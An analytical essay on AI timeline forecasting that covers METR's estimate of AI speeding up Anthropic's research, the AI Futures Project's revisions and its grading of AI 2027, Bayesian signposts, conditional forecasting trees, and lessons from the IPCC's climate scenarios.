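METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Its estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration applies only to October 2026, and it thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. Outsiders can't check the 80% because of the redactions, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement published by ETV Bharat in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up could give other developers a roadmap.

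Anthropic's estimates were not far from METR's. Its public risk report in August put the effect of AI on its research below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just under two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. This similarity makes it less likely that METR misread the data, but both organizations' estimates rely on the same company's records.

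### Keeping only the simulations that match

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from METR's study that AI now speeds up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. One way to get this number is to take 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. The same calculation gives 1.2 at the bottom of METR's range, 2.4 at the top and 1.3 for the estimate that includes other companies' models.

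Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance to an AI-driven speed-up of at least 1.7x in November 2026. In response, Lifland and colleagues kept the model and its parameter distributions unchanged, discarded the simulation runs that did not match METR's result, and looked at when SAR arrived in the rest. The median was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026, the dates moved later, because runs that fit both figures grow more slowly than runs that only have to fit the November one.

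Filtering is a legitimate way to learn from data, and it adjusts related inputs together. For example, a run with a high speed-up today usually also has AI with good research taste. But filtering assumes that the model's structure is right, and a very surprising result is also evidence against the structure or the measurement. Suppose someone was 80% confident in the model, which gave METR's result a 4% chance, and thought the result had a 30% chance if the model was wrong or the measurement misleading. (The 80% and 30% are invented.) After seeing the result, their confidence in the model should fall to about 35%. Filtering alone can't make this adjustment. Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons why their model was wrong but reached no strong conclusions.

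The filtered runs also produce checkable claims. In the median run, AI had already matched a median researcher's research taste by September 2026. Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research that give this some support, in which Claude Opus 5 did about as well as expert humans on research-taste tasks with verifiable answers. But METR failed to get useful new evaluations from AI systems, which suggests otherwise.

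Lifland and colleagues stress that AI must make each employee much more than 1.7 times as productive to speed up progress 1.7x, because progress also depends on compute. With Kwa's inputs at the middle of their ranges, a labour uplift of 1.7x raises research output by only about 12%, and raising output 1.7x takes a labour uplift of about 12x. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of about 12x with their best internal model in October, according to The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, but METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence, according to Infobae.

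OpenAI asked its researchers a more useful question, which was how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40%. If 60 people with agents are worth 100 without them, the uplift is about 1.7x. An uplift of 12x would be worth giving up more than 90% of the team. OpenAI may be behind Anthropic. If it isn't, either labour matters far more to progress than Kwa assumed or AI accounts for less of Anthropic's acceleration than METR thinks.

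Kwa's model would have missed METR's result as well. With every input at its midpoint, the model predicts that AI would raise research output by about 20% by late October 2026. It gets near 1.7x only when the highest starting level of automation, the fastest growth in automation and the largest role for labour are combined.

### How the dates moved

The revisions are easy to misread because the AI Futures Project changed the milestone it emphasised from AC to SAR. Halstead published his first forecast in August.

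| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Halstead's median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | AC | late 2029 | early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | AC | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| August 2026 | SAR | around the end of 2028 | later than Kokotajlo's | later than Kokotajlo's |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

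The November forecast is conditional on nobody substantially and deliberately slowing AI development. In August the forecasters had already begun to assume that development goes as fast as technically possible. Before that they had not been clear about this assumption, and what some of them assumed differed from what their published materials implied. The forecasts in the earlier rows may therefore be for a slightly different question.

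| Revision | New evidence | Changed modelling or judgment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2026 | Time horizons of Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and METR's revised measurements | Shorter doubling times, and a lower time horizon required for AC in Kokotajlo's version |
| August 2026 | Anthropic's staff survey and early tests of research taste | Uplift and revenue added as methods, and time added for training new models |
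| November 2026 | METR's study of Anthropic | Simulations filtered to match the study, and several simple extrapolations added |

The April revision was due mostly to evidence. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time of time horizons from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. They did so partly because of results from newly tested models and partly because METR remeasured old ones. METR (2026) lowered its time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5, which made the trend steeper without any new progress in AI.

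Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% time horizon required for AC from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. A plain exponential starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 42 minutes gives a rough estimate of each change's effect. The shorter doubling time brings AC forward by about 20 months, and the lower requirement by another six. His actual median moved by only about 18 months, but if the two changes contributed in similar proportions, the doubling time accounted for roughly three-quarters of the shift.

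In August the modelling changed much more than the dates did. Kokotajlo started from the model's output and moved it a month earlier, because events seemed to be going about 75% as fast as in *AI 2027*. Lifland moved it later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. He had also gone later than the *AI 2027* model, choosing a median of 2030 when the model gave December 2028, and he now thinks 2030 was the better forecast. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of AC by January 2030 was overconfident and lowered it to 60%. Although Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same model, their medians for the same milestone were more than two years apart.

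The November revision is the hardest to divide into new evidence, judgment and modeling. METR's study is new evidence, but the 1.7x figure depends on METR's judgment about the role of AI, and turning that figure into a 2027 date requires a model. Kokotajlo's median for SAR moved at least a year earlier, and the other forecasters' medians moved further. The forecasters gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

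### When methods agree

In August, Kokotajlo was struck that uplift, revenue and time horizons gave nearly the same date for AC. He had chosen the inputs without calculating the results in his head, and the agreement made him somewhat more confident. It also encouraged Lifland and colleagues.

Agreement like this provides some support. If the time horizon, uplift and revenue methods had given 2028, 2035 and 2050, at least two of them would have been badly wrong. But the methods are far from independent. The same person guessed the inputs for all of them, with the same sense of how close AC was. Each method only determines how much effective compute AC needs, and the same simulation then calculates when effective compute will reach that level. If the simulation makes effective compute grow too fast, all three dates will be too early. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously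 biased towards their existing views, and Lifland looked at the results of the simple uplift model before setting his uplift inputs.

Agreement between Kwa's model and the larger one has a similar limit. Kwa found it reassuring that his simpler model gave fairly similar conclusions, and the agreement suggests that those conclusions don't depend on the details he removed. But he designed his model as a simplification of the larger one and took many inputs from existing timeline models, so the two results aren't independent.

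In November, Lifland and colleagues put several more methods beside the filtered model:

| Method | Arrival of SAR |
| --- | --- |
| AI Futures Model, runs with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift gained per benchmark point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the automation levels Anthropic reports for its own research | Late 2027 |
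| Tom Davidson's toy model, if software progress alone can feed an intelligence explosion | During 2027 |
| Extending staff's self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |

Most of the estimates in this table depend on Anthropic's data, METR's study or both. If Anthropic's progress was unusually fast because it was catching up with its rivals, several of them are too early for the same reason. Most of the simple extrapolations also leave out further acceleration from automation, which would make them all too late. The forecasters compiled the table after METR's result had changed their minds, so it is weaker evidence than predictions made beforehand would be.

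Evidence from other companies would be more independent. OpenAI's measurements suggest rapid but uneven improvement. In October its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those for launching them and 25% of those for writing code to run finished models. A company that can automate monitoring but not the other two still needs many of its people. That makes a smooth extrapolation to SAR within a year harder to accept, though success rates on long tasks had roughly doubled since March.

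### Fragility or learning

A forecast should change when important evidence arrives, but a forecaster who uses evidence well should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, since they could then have made it already. Kokotajlo's three revisions in 2026 all moved to earlier dates. If each direction were equally likely, three revisions would all go the same way a quarter of the time, so this alone is weak evidence that the direction was predictable. In 2025 the group had mostly moved to later dates.

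The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, makes a stronger case that the November revision was overdue. He notes that six weeks before METR's report, the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 already included an estimate of at least a 1.5x speed-up, and that people inside the companies had been warning of short timelines. In his view, anyone who made a major update was probably right to, but had made a mistake earlier. This criticism seems fair for the last few weeks before the report, but it is less convincing for August, when much of the evidence came from staff surveys that forecasters had good reason to distrust. Greenblatt, who follows these measurements closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x during 2026.

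The size of the revisions is easier to defend for Lifland than for Kokotajlo. In August, Lifland gave AC an 80% chance of arriving between June 2027 and October 2070. With a range that wide, the median can be expected to move by two or three years as evidence accumulates, and anyone who had planned only around January 2030 was ignoring most of his forecast. Kokotajlo's range for AC was much narrower, from January 2027 to April 2030. His new median for SAR is still compatible with that range, but his model had given a probability of under 4% to something that METR's central estimate implied was true within three months. If METR is right, the model was overconfident about the present, which is a more serious fault than being uncertain about 2030.

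With the uplift method, the choice between growth curves that fit the data about equally well no longer moves the AC forecast by two decades. However, the forecasts now depend heavily on how much AI is already speeding up research, and estimates of that differ widely. If the true speed-up is 1.2x or 1.3x, which METR's uncertainty allows, most of the reason for the November revision disappears. A single study with mostly redacted evidence has moved the SAR forecast by a year or more, so a correction to that study could move it back.

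McCandlish said in November that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace of progress. The forecasts will also be tested soon, because half of the simulations that match METR's central figure reach SAR by February 2027. If AI systems still depend on people to choose the experiments that summer, those simulations will have been wrong.

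## How can a scenario be checked against events without a full model?

The AI Futures Model needs 33 parameters and a simulation to produce a date. A reader with only a written scenario can compare its claims with events as the predicted dates arrive. This takes much less work than building a model, but the result depends on which claims are compared and how they are combined.

### Grading AI 2027

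*AI 2027* makes many dated numerical predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared those for 2025 with what had happened by the end of that year. It expressed each result as a pace relative to the scenario, so a measure that took twice as long to make the predicted progress would have a pace of 50%. The overall pace was about 65%. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project put it at 70% to 90%, depending on the measures and the type of average, and used 75% in its calculations.

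A pace can be turned into a date:

real date = start + (date in the story − start) / pace

The story starts in April 2025, 21 months before coding becomes fully automated. At a pace of 65%, the 21 months become 32.

| Pace | Coding fully automated | Superintelligence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% (the story) | start of 2027 | end of 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
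| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 60% | March 2028 | November 2029 |

This calculation assumes that the pace stays constant. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in training compute and research staff to slow, and accounting for this moved their dates for the 65% pace to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. They had to use the AI Futures Model for this correction, so the corrected dates depend on that model.

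A larger problem is that the 2025 part of the scenario mostly continues existing trends, while the 2027 part depends on AI systems speeding up AI research. Even if progress in 2025 had matched the scenario exactly, it would not have shown that this feedback loop would work as described.

### What the average hides

The individual results varied widely:

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
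| SWE-bench Verified | Rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| 80% time horizon, compared with a central run of the timeline model | Pace of 100% | Pace of 104% |
| 80% time horizon, compared with the faulty public graph | Pace of 100% | Pace of 66% |

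Seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute. To keep compute from dominating, Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the predictions within each category before averaging the categories, which gave 58% to 66%. Averaging the individual predictions would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. For values from 58% to 84%, the formula gives dates for full automation of coding from May 2027 to April 2028, so the choice of averaging method alone can change the date by 11 months.

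The rise from 65% to 75% is also hard to interpret. For the August grading, the AI Futures Project dropped older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which removed the large miss on SWE-bench Verified. It also dropped the compute predictions for late 2025. Progress may have sped up, but some of the rise could come from grading a different set of claims.

AI's uplift to research lagged furthest, with a pace of only 17% in the February grading. A blogger argued that this was the most important figure because the scenario's 2027 events depend on AI accelerating its own development. On this view, the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction, which are less directly related to what AI can do in practice.

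Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that they had mainly changed their minds about the starting point. When they wrote *AI 2027*, METR had not yet published its trial in which AI slowed developers down. In comments on the grading, the AI Futures Project said its estimate for early 2025 had therefore been too high, and that its estimate for late 2025 was close to its original estimate for the start of the year.

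Suppose, with invented numbers, that a story has uplift rising from 1.10 in April to 1.20 in December, and its author later decides that the true values were 1.02 and 1.12. Measured from the story's starting point, uplift gained only 0.02 of the expected 0.10, a pace of 20%. Measured from the corrected starting point, it gained the full 0.10, a pace of 100%. Uplift is then about six months behind the story but growing just as fast, so it would be a serious mistake to divide the time to each later event by 0.2.

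The reply therefore answers the most alarming reading of the 17%, but the blogger was right that an average can hide the measure that matters most, uplift, which also has the worst data. Lifland called his figures educated guesses, so neither 17% nor 100% is very reliable. Kokotajlo added that AI companies' revenue, which also reflects practical usefulness, had moved ahead of the scenario since the grading.

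Predictions in words are even harder to grade. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of those for 2025 to be on pace, but one long passage, about how companies train models to follow a written specification, was already true when they published it. A reader complained that they had predicted companies would update models "frequently" without defining the word. The predictions for mid-2026 have been less accurate. In the scenario, China's government recognizes AI's importance and consolidates the country's AI projects, but the AI Futures Project had seen no sign of this by August. The scenario's biggest numerical miss was public salience, the importance people attach to AI. The survey the group had chosen showed no progress, though AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier, and the group wondered whether it had picked the wrong measure.

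### A longer record: "What 2026 looks like"

Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* (2021) can be checked against more years of events. He wrote it more than a year before ChatGPT came out. He started with a history of 2022, then wrote one for each year through 2026, assuming each time that the earlier histories had come true. He expected the real world to diverge from it quickly.

In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a reader picked out 35 predictions for the first three years and judged each one:

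| Year | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong | Share right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |

One of Kokotajlo's best predictions was that the largest training run by 2024 would use about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A commenter pointed out that xAI's Grok-2 had used about 3 × 10^25. The technical predictions seemed more accurate than the ones about society. Kokotajlo had expected AI propaganda to help split the internet into separate political territories by 2026. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had basically missed on this. He had also overestimated how fast companies could build chip factories. Some events came earlier than he expected. Scott Alexander notes in *Introducing AI 2027* that the United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, not 2024,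 and that AI beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2022, not 2025.

The record is impressive for a story written in 2021, though it is hard to say how impressive. The evaluator spent about an hour on the grading, relied mostly on intuition and had to decide which sentences counted as predictions. Kokotajlo gave no probabilities, so nobody can check whether 19 fully correct predictions out of 35 was more or less than he should have expected. There is also no obvious baseline. He challenged critics to produce an equally detailed scenario of their own from 2021, and without several of those it is hard to separate skill from luck. He told Collier that he had probably been lucky with the exact years.

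The record supports the first half of *AI 2027* more than the second. Kokotajlo pointed out that the earlier story covered the steps from text predictors to chatbots to agents, while *AI 2027* adds several more, including large groups of cooperating agents, new architectures and an intelligence explosion. He thought stories with more such steps would generally be harder to get right.

### Signposts and how far to move

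Grading shows how well one scenario is doing, but choosing between scenarios requires *signposts*, observable events that are more likely in one scenario than in another. It helps to name them in advance. In *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), a forecaster graded a 2024 essay that had predicted AGI by 2027. The forecaster judged three of its major predictions to be on track, one wrong and four undecided, and stated what evidence would reverse each verdict.

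Bayes' rule gives the size of the change in belief after a signpost appears:

new odds of A against B = old odds × (chance of the signpost in A / chance of the signpost in B)

Suppose there are only two scenarios. In Takeoff, automated research greatly speeds up AI progress before 2030, and in Plateau, progress levels off. The signpost is an AI system completing a software project of several weeks on its own by the end of 2027. A forecaster starts with a 30% probability of Takeoff and gives the signpost an 80% chance in Takeoff and a 20% chance in Plateau. The numbers are invented.

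If the signpost appears, the odds of Takeoff go from 30:70 to 120:70, which is a probability of 63%. If it doesn't, the forecaster multiplies the odds by 20/80 instead (the chances of *not* seeing it), and the probability falls to 10%. Other starting points give:

| Probability of Takeoff beforehand | If the signpost appears | If it does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 31% | 3% |
| 20% | 50% | 6% |
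| 30% | 63% | 10% |
| 50% | 80% | 20% |

The calculation needs a prior probability, but a rough one is often enough. Suppose a government would begin emergency preparations if Takeoff became more likely than not. After seeing the signpost, it should begin them if its prior was above 20%, so its advisers don't have to settle whether the right prior was 25% or 40%.

The probability of the signpost in each scenario needs at least as much care. If the forecaster had given the signpost a 60% chance in Plateau instead of 20%, seeing it would raise the probability of Takeoff only from 30% to 36%. Even dramatic news can be weak evidence if it is likely in both scenarios. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a set of scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, describes a plateau in which the largest public models of mid-2026 still use well over 10^27 FLOP, because companies had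 funded the data centres before the slowdown. Rapid growth in compute during 2026 is therefore poor evidence against such a plateau, although almost half of the graded predictions in *AI 2027* were about compute.

Benchmark scores can have the same weakness. According to Epoch AI, Lifland and the startup Mechanize disagree on a crucial point, which is how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards human-level machines. A high score would do little to settle that disagreement, so they would need a signpost based on real work.

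Counting related signposts separately exaggerates the evidence. Two independent signposts like the one in the example would raise the probability of Takeoff from 30% to 87%. If the second always follows from the first, the probability should stay at 63% after the second. Scores on two coding benchmarks are probably closer to this case, since the same improvement in a model tends to raise both.

A signpost also has to be open to only one interpretation. Lifland and Kokotajlo planned to watch the 80% time horizon during 2026. At the speed of *AI 2027*, their older timeline model gives a horizon of about three work weeks by the end of 2026, while a trajectory from the newer model gives about a year. A reader asked which was the prediction. A horizon of two months would be ahead of the first and far behind the second. Lifland and Kokotajlo also guessed that even at the end of 2026 it would be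 hard to be highly confident about whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

### Questions about what would change a forecast

Signposts can come from the scenarios themselves. In a 2020 Foreign Affairs article, J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed that planners write clusters of short-range forecasting questions for each scenario. The forecasts would give an early indication of which scenario was becoming more likely.

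Experts can also suggest signposts by answering conditional questions about how a forecast would change if some earlier event occurred. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested this at the Forecasting Research Institute by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each interviewee first estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would substantially change that estimate. A conditional tree links such events to the final outcome and records how much each one raises or lowers the outcome's probability.

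The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how their forecast of extinction would change depending on whether it happened. From these answers the researchers calculated each question's *value of information*, which is how much learning the answer should be expected to change someone's belief.

A simple version is the average size of the change. In the Takeoff example, the signpost has a 38% chance of appearing, which would raise the probability of Takeoff by 33 points, and a 62% chance of not appearing, which would lower it by 20. The average change is about 25 points. A spectacular warning sign can be less useful to track than an ordinary one because it is less likely to appear. For example, suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening in Takeoff and a 0.1% chance in Plateau. Seeing it would raise the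 probability of Takeoff from 30% to 96%, but it has less than a 2% chance of happening, so the average change is only about two points.

McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten platform questions, and those due by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions. The answer to their best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response, would remove only about 6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction, compared with 0.3% for the best platform question.

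The sample was very small, and participants spent at most a minute on each forecast. The popular questions were also easy to beat, because people forecast them out of interest and nobody had chosen them as indicators of extinction.

Conditional answers are easy to misread as claims about causes. Experts thought extinction more than twice as likely if, by 2030, AI systems had deprived many people in some country of things like money, movement or the vote. A commenter found this odd, since such a shock might lead governments to take the danger seriously. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question. It also cited its related study, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, in which the participants most concerned about AI gave a *lower* risk of extinction after a series of escalating disasters, mostly because they expected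 society to respond. An event can raise a forecast by revealing that the world is more dangerous than people thought, even if the event itself makes the world safer. Planners deciding what to do need to ask about those two effects separately.

People may also disagree about which questions matter. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* warns that people who disagree often divide up the world differently, so a shared list of questions can miss what one side considers important. Conditional forecasts are also difficult to score. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) pairs each of four indicators with the extinction question, and forecasters give one probability assuming the indicator happens and another assuming it doesn't. Only one forecast in each pair can ever be scored, and the series runs until 2100.

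Timelines would suit the method better because the outcome is closer in time. For Qureshi's pathways, one could ask a forecaster for two probabilities of TAI by 2035, one if the largest training run stops growing before 2029 and one if it keeps growing. The difference would show how much the forecaster relies on compute scaling.

### Scenario sets without probabilities

Many scenario sets give no probabilities. Özcan and colleagues present five plausible futures and say they are not predicting a single outcome. Their scenarios differ in how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is, though they acknowledge that neither dimension is precisely defined. The OECD's 2026 paper on trajectories to 2030 uses pace alone. In its four scenarios, all treated as plausible, progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Forecasters could make these four mutually exclusive by setting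 thresholds on a chosen measure, then give them probabilities that sum to 100%. This is harder for Özcan and colleagues' scenarios, because events could match one on speed and another on concentration.

However, the five stories contain more dated details that someone could score. These come from the plateau scenario:

| Claim | Date in the story | What a scorer would need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One European country's top AI company almost matches the leaders | End of 2025 | A ranking and a maximum gap |
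| The largest public models use well over 10^27 FLOP | Mid-2026 | Reliable estimates of training compute |
| Coding agents are routine in software teams | Mid-2026 | A survey and a threshold |
| Progress in capabilities has levelled off further | Late 2026 | A named measure and a minimum slowdown |
| The US, EU and China ban open publication of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP | First half of 2028, in one ending | The text of the laws |

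The last claim is almost ready to score. The compute claim looks precise but may be impossible to settle, because companies rarely disclose compute figures. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought that no training run by the end of 2025 had been much larger than GPT-4.5's, but they were extremely uncertain.

The plateau is the most useful of the claims for 2026 because the faster scenarios don't include it. METR's November results are strong evidence against it, at least for software. The spread of coding agents is consistent with a plateau but would also fit the faster scenarios, so it is only weak evidence for one.

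The plateau scenario can also be turned into a conditional question. In early 2027 a leading company starts a training run with five times the compute of any earlier public model. In one ending the resulting agent is only slightly better, and investors leave. In the other it works reliably for long periods, a rival's openly released model soon matches it, and criminals use modified copies for mass hacking. Özcan and colleagues don't say which ending is more likely, but a panel could estimate the chance that a fivefold increase in compute produces a reliable agent, and then the chance of mass hacking if it does.

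## When is a qualitative report more useful than a number?

Forecasters could put a probability on most branches of a written scenario, but neither Özcan and colleagues nor Qureshi did so. The AI Futures Project published a scenario together with a model, and people have argued since about whether a weakly supported number is better than none. Climate scientists had much the same argument 25 years ago, and some of its consequences are now visible.

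### The argument over publishing a flawed model

Two people who both call short timelines plausible may not notice that they disagree until one says 5% and the other says 40%. They can then look for the assumption that separates them, and someone can score their forecasts later. A planner can also use a probability to decide whether a precaution is worth its cost. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million and would prevent $200 million of damage if TAI arrives by 2030. It is worth buying only if the chance of TAI by 2030 is above 5%.

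titotal accepts that rough models can be useful exercises, but objects to people "taking shoddy toy models seriously and basing life decisions on them", which titotal says has happened with *AI 2027*. Casual readers who see the data and graphs may assume that the forecast is rigorous. Almost a million people visited the group's website within weeks of publication, and few of them can have read the code, in which titotal found several of the model's faults. titotal offered no alternative forecast, on the grounds that precise yearly forecasts make people overconfident and leave them unprepared if events turn out stranger than expected.

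Lifland and Kokotajlo gave two reasons for publishing anyway. The first was that a published model lets readers see where a date comes from, so that they can criticise it and other forecasters can build on it. The second was that they considered theirs the least bad timeline model available, and they challenged others to do better. Titotal's critique supports the first reason, because titotal could not have found the mismatches between text and code if the group had published only a date. Building the model also changed the forecasters' own views. Kokotajlo moved his median later, to 2028, in significant part because of it.

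Their defence is weaker on caveats. The website's front page compared the task to predicting how a third world war would go, but the timeline forecast had no prominent warning that many of its inputs were guesses. Lifland agreed that this could give people the wrong impression. He hesitated to add a warning because readers new to this kind of forecasting might then dismiss the model as useless, though he admitted that this might be motivated reasoning. He also pointed out that the first graph showed three forecasts, including one by a group called FutureSearch with a median of 2032. That may well help more than a disclaimer, because seeing three different curves makes it hard to believe that the data support only one date.

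One commenter argued that a forecaster who picks the inputs of a very sensitive model by feel might as well draw the graph by hand. Another saw the model as a check that the story was consistent with existing trends, rather than as the source of the group's beliefs. This more modest role fits Lifland's account of how the group wrote the story. But the check is easy to pass, because a forecaster who can explain away a few data points can find a curve for almost any date. titotal's six curves have superhuman coders arriving anywhere from 2026 to never.

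A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum admired the critique but rejected its practical conclusion, because people who ignore a bad forecast still act on some forecast, usually the unstated one that life will go on much as before. The writer thought that most people were underreacting to AI, and that saving less or delaying children for a few years was a fair hedge against early TAI. Delaying children may be riskier than the writer allows, since not everyone who delays can have them later. The point about unstated forecasts is right, but it shows only that people should prepare for a real chance of early TAI. A report like Qureshi's could persuade them to do that without a model that estimates the year TAI will arrive.

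### What detail adds to a story

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, the podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland said that a vague claim is more likely to be true, but a specific one gives people something to accept, reject or build on, even if it is improbable. People who broadly agree with a scenario can also use it to decide what to work on. He added that a story reaches a wider audience than an abstract argument and makes the subject feel more real. This attracts attention, but it also makes the story seem more probable than it is, as Tversky and Kahneman's experiments would suggest.

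Writing a story can also reveal problems that calculating a median date would miss. The group tried to write a good ending in which making AI safe takes much longer than a few months, but could not find political events that seemed realistic and allowed such a long slowdown. Lifland considered this worth knowing. The failure is only weak evidence that such a slowdown is unlikely, because a future that is hard to write may still happen.

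The group also worried that a single ending would make them look more certain than they were, which was one reason they wrote two. But both endings follow the same rapid takeoff in 2027, so they show readers that the outcome is uncertain without showing that the date is uncertain too.

### The climate scenarios that had no probabilities

In 2000 the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. Six modelling teams built them around four storylines, which differed in population, economic growth, technology and how closely the world's regions cooperated. The IPCC called all 40 "equally valid with no assigned probabilities of occurrence".

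The following May, the climatologist Stephen Schneider (2001) objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, published in the journal *Nature*. He argued that the first step in combating global warming was to assess how likely it was. Two members of the scenario team, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), replied in July with *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*. They wanted researchers to study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess which was most likely.

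Schneider (2006), in *Climate Change*, argues that risk is probability multiplied by consequences, and that a politician weighing global warming against housing or health research needs both. If scientists won't estimate the odds, politicians will have to guess what the experts think. Schneider regularly asked his audiences whether a world of egalitarian sharing was more probable than one of personal gain and heavy use of fossil fuels. Of the thousands of people who voted, no more than six or so thought it was, yet the IPCC treated the two scenarios as equally sound. He adds that scientists aren't all working to stop the next ten-kilometre asteroid because they know the odds of an impact are about one in 100 million a year.

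The asteroid example shows why odds matter, but it doesn't show that anyone can estimate them for the economy of 2100. Scientists can count past asteroid impacts, but they have nothing similar to count for future societies. This is close to the scenario team's main argument, which van Vuuren, de Vries and colleagues (2008) summarise in *Conditional probabilistic estimates of 21st century greenhouse gas emissions* as the claim that social systems differ fundamentally from natural ones. On this view, experts who assign probabilities in ignorance only hide the uncertainty behind a spurious opinion. Schneider's side answered that natural scientists also have to estimate probabilities for systems they can't measure, and that an expert's subjective estimate is still better than a user's.

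Users soon did what Schneider had predicted. In 2001 two climate scientists, Wigley and Raper, wanted to make probabilistic statements about future temperatures, so they treated the "equally valid" scenarios as equally likely. Their probabilities therefore depended on which scenarios the modelling teams had happened to write.

A later scenario called RCP8.5 caused more lasting confusion. Researchers published it in 2011 as the highest-emissions scenario in the next set. In it, carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100 and coal use grows fivefold. Hausfather, Peters and Forster write in *On the death of RCP8.5* that the researchers intended it as a worst case, at about the 90th percentile of the available scenarios without climate policy. Many people presented it as the most likely "business as usual" future, partly because the energy modellers who develop scenarios and the climate scientists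 who use them communicated poorly. Climate Matters, a University of Hamburg blog, quotes the IPCC's 2022 warning against presenting high-end scenarios in this way.

The new scenarios in Van Vuuren (2026) no longer include emissions that high, because cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent emission trends have made them implausible. President Trump responded that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong, treating a worst case as a failed prediction. The same could easily happen to *AI 2027* if 2027 ends without superintelligence.

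Treating RCP8.5 as the expected future also exaggerates how much the world has achieved since. Hausfather and colleagues calculate that expected warming by 2100 is 1.7°C lower than in RCP8.5, but only about 0.7°C lower than the average of the scenarios without climate policy. Retiring the scenario doesn't rule out extreme warming either. The World Climate Research Programme's *cmip7 scenarios explainer* warns that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100, because nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate will respond.

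A published probability might have prevented some of this. Other researchers have since put the chance of exceeding RCP8.5's level of heating by 2100 at 0.5%, which is too low to call business as usual. But the people who misused the scenario had already overlooked its rank near the top of the published scenarios, and they might have overlooked a probability too. That rank was also not equivalent to a 10% chance, because it only compared the scenario with other published ones. Any probability from 2011 would have needed revising as solar power became cheaper. Odds for AI scenarios can go out of date within months, so forecasters should always publish them with a date.

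### Policies that work in several scenarios

Nakicenovic later helped propose a way to make decisions without settling this dispute. *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) covers cases of *deep uncertainty*, in which decision-makers do not know or cannot agree on how a system works, how probable the inputs are, or how to value the results. The usual method is to agree on probabilities first and then choose the policy with the best expected result. Lempert and colleagues instead start from the available policies and ask when each would do badly. They look for a *robust* policy, one that performs well compared with the alternatives in a wide range of scenarios, even if another policy does better in most of them.

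Both methods can use the same simulation. A forecaster would usually run a timeline model thousands of times and report the distribution of dates. Lempert and colleagues would instead separate the runs in which a given safety plan works from those in which it fails, find what the failures have in common, and look for a cheap way to guard against them.

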